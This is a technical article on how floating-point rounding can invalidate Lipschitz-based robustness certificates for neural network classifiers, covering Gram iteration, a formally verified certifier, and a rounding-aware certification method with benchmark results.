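For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius is exact without rounding. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, computed the radius in floating point and searched just inside it for inputs with a different label. On random linear classifiers, they found such inputs about half the time when they used a rounded value for the size of the perturbation, and about 5% of the time when they used a rigorous upper bound instead. On linear classifiers trained to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, the highest rates were 23.24% and 0.16%, respectively.

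The error depends on the number of inputs and their size, so subtracting a small safety constant from every radius doesn't solve the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was off by up to about 1,000. They fix this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up at every step. They then report the lower limit of the radius. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

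Deep networks add the problem of the spectral norm, which power iteration approaches from below and Gram iteration from above. Gram iteration replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking n square roots of the result undoes the squaring. For the matrix diag(3, 4), whose spectral norm is 4, the two methods give:

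| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.54 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.78 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 4.002 |

Stopping early makes the Gram value looser, but it remains valid. In every row of the table, the power iteration value is too low to use in a certificate.

In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) compared Gram iteration with power iteration on random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps, while power iteration often needed more than 2,000 and stayed below the true norm throughout. For one convolution in a trained ResNet-18, an earlier bound that relies on power iteration gave 2.03, against a reference value of 2.05. An underestimate of this size in each of 18 layers would make a certified radius about 19% too large.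 The reference value came from 100 steps of power iteration, so the true norm may be higher still.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs that each procedure meets its stated guarantees. The proof covers the Gram iteration and the final comparison of each lead with K times the radius. The program works with exact fractions. To keep them short, it truncates entries to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a bound on the resulting error to the norm. It computes square roots by a method that always approaches the answer from above.

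The faults that Tobler and colleagues found in the GloRo code show why they wanted a proof about the program itself:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. This is the bug behind the false certificates that Tobler and colleagues obtained by halving and doubling weights. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, it gives a norm of about 0.0000094.
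- If all the scores were equal, the code certified the prediction at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- For weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding turned the Lipschitz constants into zero, so every input received a certificate at every radius.

Only the last of these is a rounding error, but exact arithmetic and a checked proof rule out all three.

Computing the norms with exact fractions is slow, taking 17 minutes for a digit network with eight hidden layers of 128 units and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. But this is done only once per network, and each image then takes about 8 milliseconds. At a radius of 0.141, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.95%, only 0.22 percentage points below that of the unverified program.

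The proof assumes several standard facts of linear algebra and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, a gap that Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. Their certifier could therefore still certify the prediction in the 2²⁴ example if it were extended to networks with biases.

### Do Lipschitz certificates have enough slack?

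*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding in the network can invalidate the results of exact verifiers. Jia and Rinard looked for inputs at almost exactly the verified distance from a decision boundary, where the slightest error changes the answer. Szász and colleagues later built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the computer adds numbers in a certain order or at a certain precision, and every verifier they tested missed it. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it then analyses a different function from the one the computer evaluates.

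Lipschitz certificates usually understate robustness, but this slack doesn't always absorb rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a verified certifier that Murray had helped write. For each of three image networks, it reports 30 pairs of inputs for which the certificate was false in single precision. The certified radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision (float16), which keeps 11 significant bits, they rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

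Murray then searched for false certificates at radii used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, around unaltered test images and with ordinary 8-bit images as the perturbed inputs. He found none. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

The result changes if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer and set the output biases to cancel it, much as 2²⁴ cancels in the small example. Single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, and summing such large values in the output layer causes further rounding. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The Lipschitz bounds didn't change, because they ignore biases, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another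 image within that radius that the network classified differently. With larger biases, he refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, the latter being 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds separately how far the computed scores can stray from the exact ones. For a single operation, the standard model of rounding is

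computed result = exact result · (1 + δ) + η,

where |δ| is at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision, and η is a minute error that matters only for results very close to zero. Errors build up when a unit adds n products. Apart from the η terms, the sum is wrong by at most γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 784 inputs, γ is about 0.00005.

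Suppose the computed values entering a layer differ from the exact ones by at most D, and the exact values have a Euclidean length of at most r. For a ReLU layer with weights W and biases b, the difference after the layer is at most

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r + u‖b‖ + a minute term for η.

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute weights, and κ is slightly larger than γ because it also covers the rounding when the layer adds its bias. The first term is the error from earlier layers, scaled by this layer, and the rest is the error this layer adds, which grows with the size of the numbers in it. The calculation starts with D = 0 and with r equal to the norm of the image plus the radius ε, so it covers every input in the ball.

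A similar formula for the last layer bounds the error in the lead. Call this bound E₀ at the image itself and E₁ anywhere in the ball. The prediction is certified if, for every rival class,

computed lead − K · ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

The rounding error appears twice because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network. The proof moves from the computed lead at the image to the exact lead there, with error E₀, then to the exact lead at the perturbed input, with a change of at most K · ε, and then to the computed lead at that input, with error E₁. In the 2²⁴ example, rounding can change the score by as much as 1 at each point, so certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a computed lead above 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. The computed lead is only 1.5, so the radius is no longer falsely certified.

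The theorem has several conditions:

- No calculation may overflow, meaning exceed the largest number the format can store. Murray's program checks this layer by layer for the whole ball.
- The activation function must act on one number at a time, map zero to zero, have a finite Lipschitz constant and cause no rounding of its own. ReLU and the absolute value qualify, but sigmoid and tanh do not. MaxMin causes no rounding either, but it compares two numbers, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.
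- The computer must round to the nearest storable number and keep very small results instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, does replace them in single precision. Murray gives slightly larger error terms for that case.

The certificate still needs upper bounds on the spectral norms. Murray runs Gram iteration in double precision and adds a bound on its rounding error, which cuts the time for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

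### How many certificates remain

The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 measurements per event, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The results in the last column use an additional double-precision run of each network to measure the rounding error at the input and the size of the numbers in each layer. These measurements tighten the bounds and keep them sound.

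| Network | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

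CIFAR-10 loses by far the most, although its network has the same hidden layers as the 62-class EMNIST network, which loses only 1.16 points. The difference comes from the images, because rounding error grows with the length of the image while K · ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image is on average about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for an EMNIST image. The allowance for rounding is therefore slightly larger than K · ε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of K · ε on EMNIST.

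The loss without measurements also rose with width, from 0.42 to 5.93 points when Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 units per layer.

Accounting for rounding removes no certificates in double precision but all of them in half precision. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, n · u is 1.5 in half precision, so the error bound exceeds the sum it applies to and Murray's program does not run. In all three formats, the method rejected every false certificate he had found. It certified nothing on the networks with the inflated biases.

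Murray also compared his program with GPUPoly, a verifier that uses linear relaxation and can account for rounding. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when it accounted for single-precision rounding, even though Murray left out part of the rounding, which favoured GPUPoly. His own program's certified accuracy fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. GPUPoly remained slightly ahead on MNIST. GPUPoly checked only a maximum-norm ball of perturbations that fits inside the Euclidean ball that Murray's program checked.

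### What remains unverified

Murray checked his theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. He tested it against the output of the Dafny certifier on three networks. The Dafny certifier has a proof about its code but ignores rounding in the network, which the newer method handles.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network once in the proof language Lean, then uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates, with an explicit model of single-precision arithmetic. The approach isn't specific to Lipschitz bounds. The proof does not yet cover the routines that run on graphics processors.

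Hardware also poses a difficulty for Murray's method. His bound holds for any order of addition, which removes one of the triggers Szász and colleagues used. But a certificate for single precision doesn't cover the same network in half precision, and specialised processors may combine or round operations in ways the floating-point model doesn't describe.
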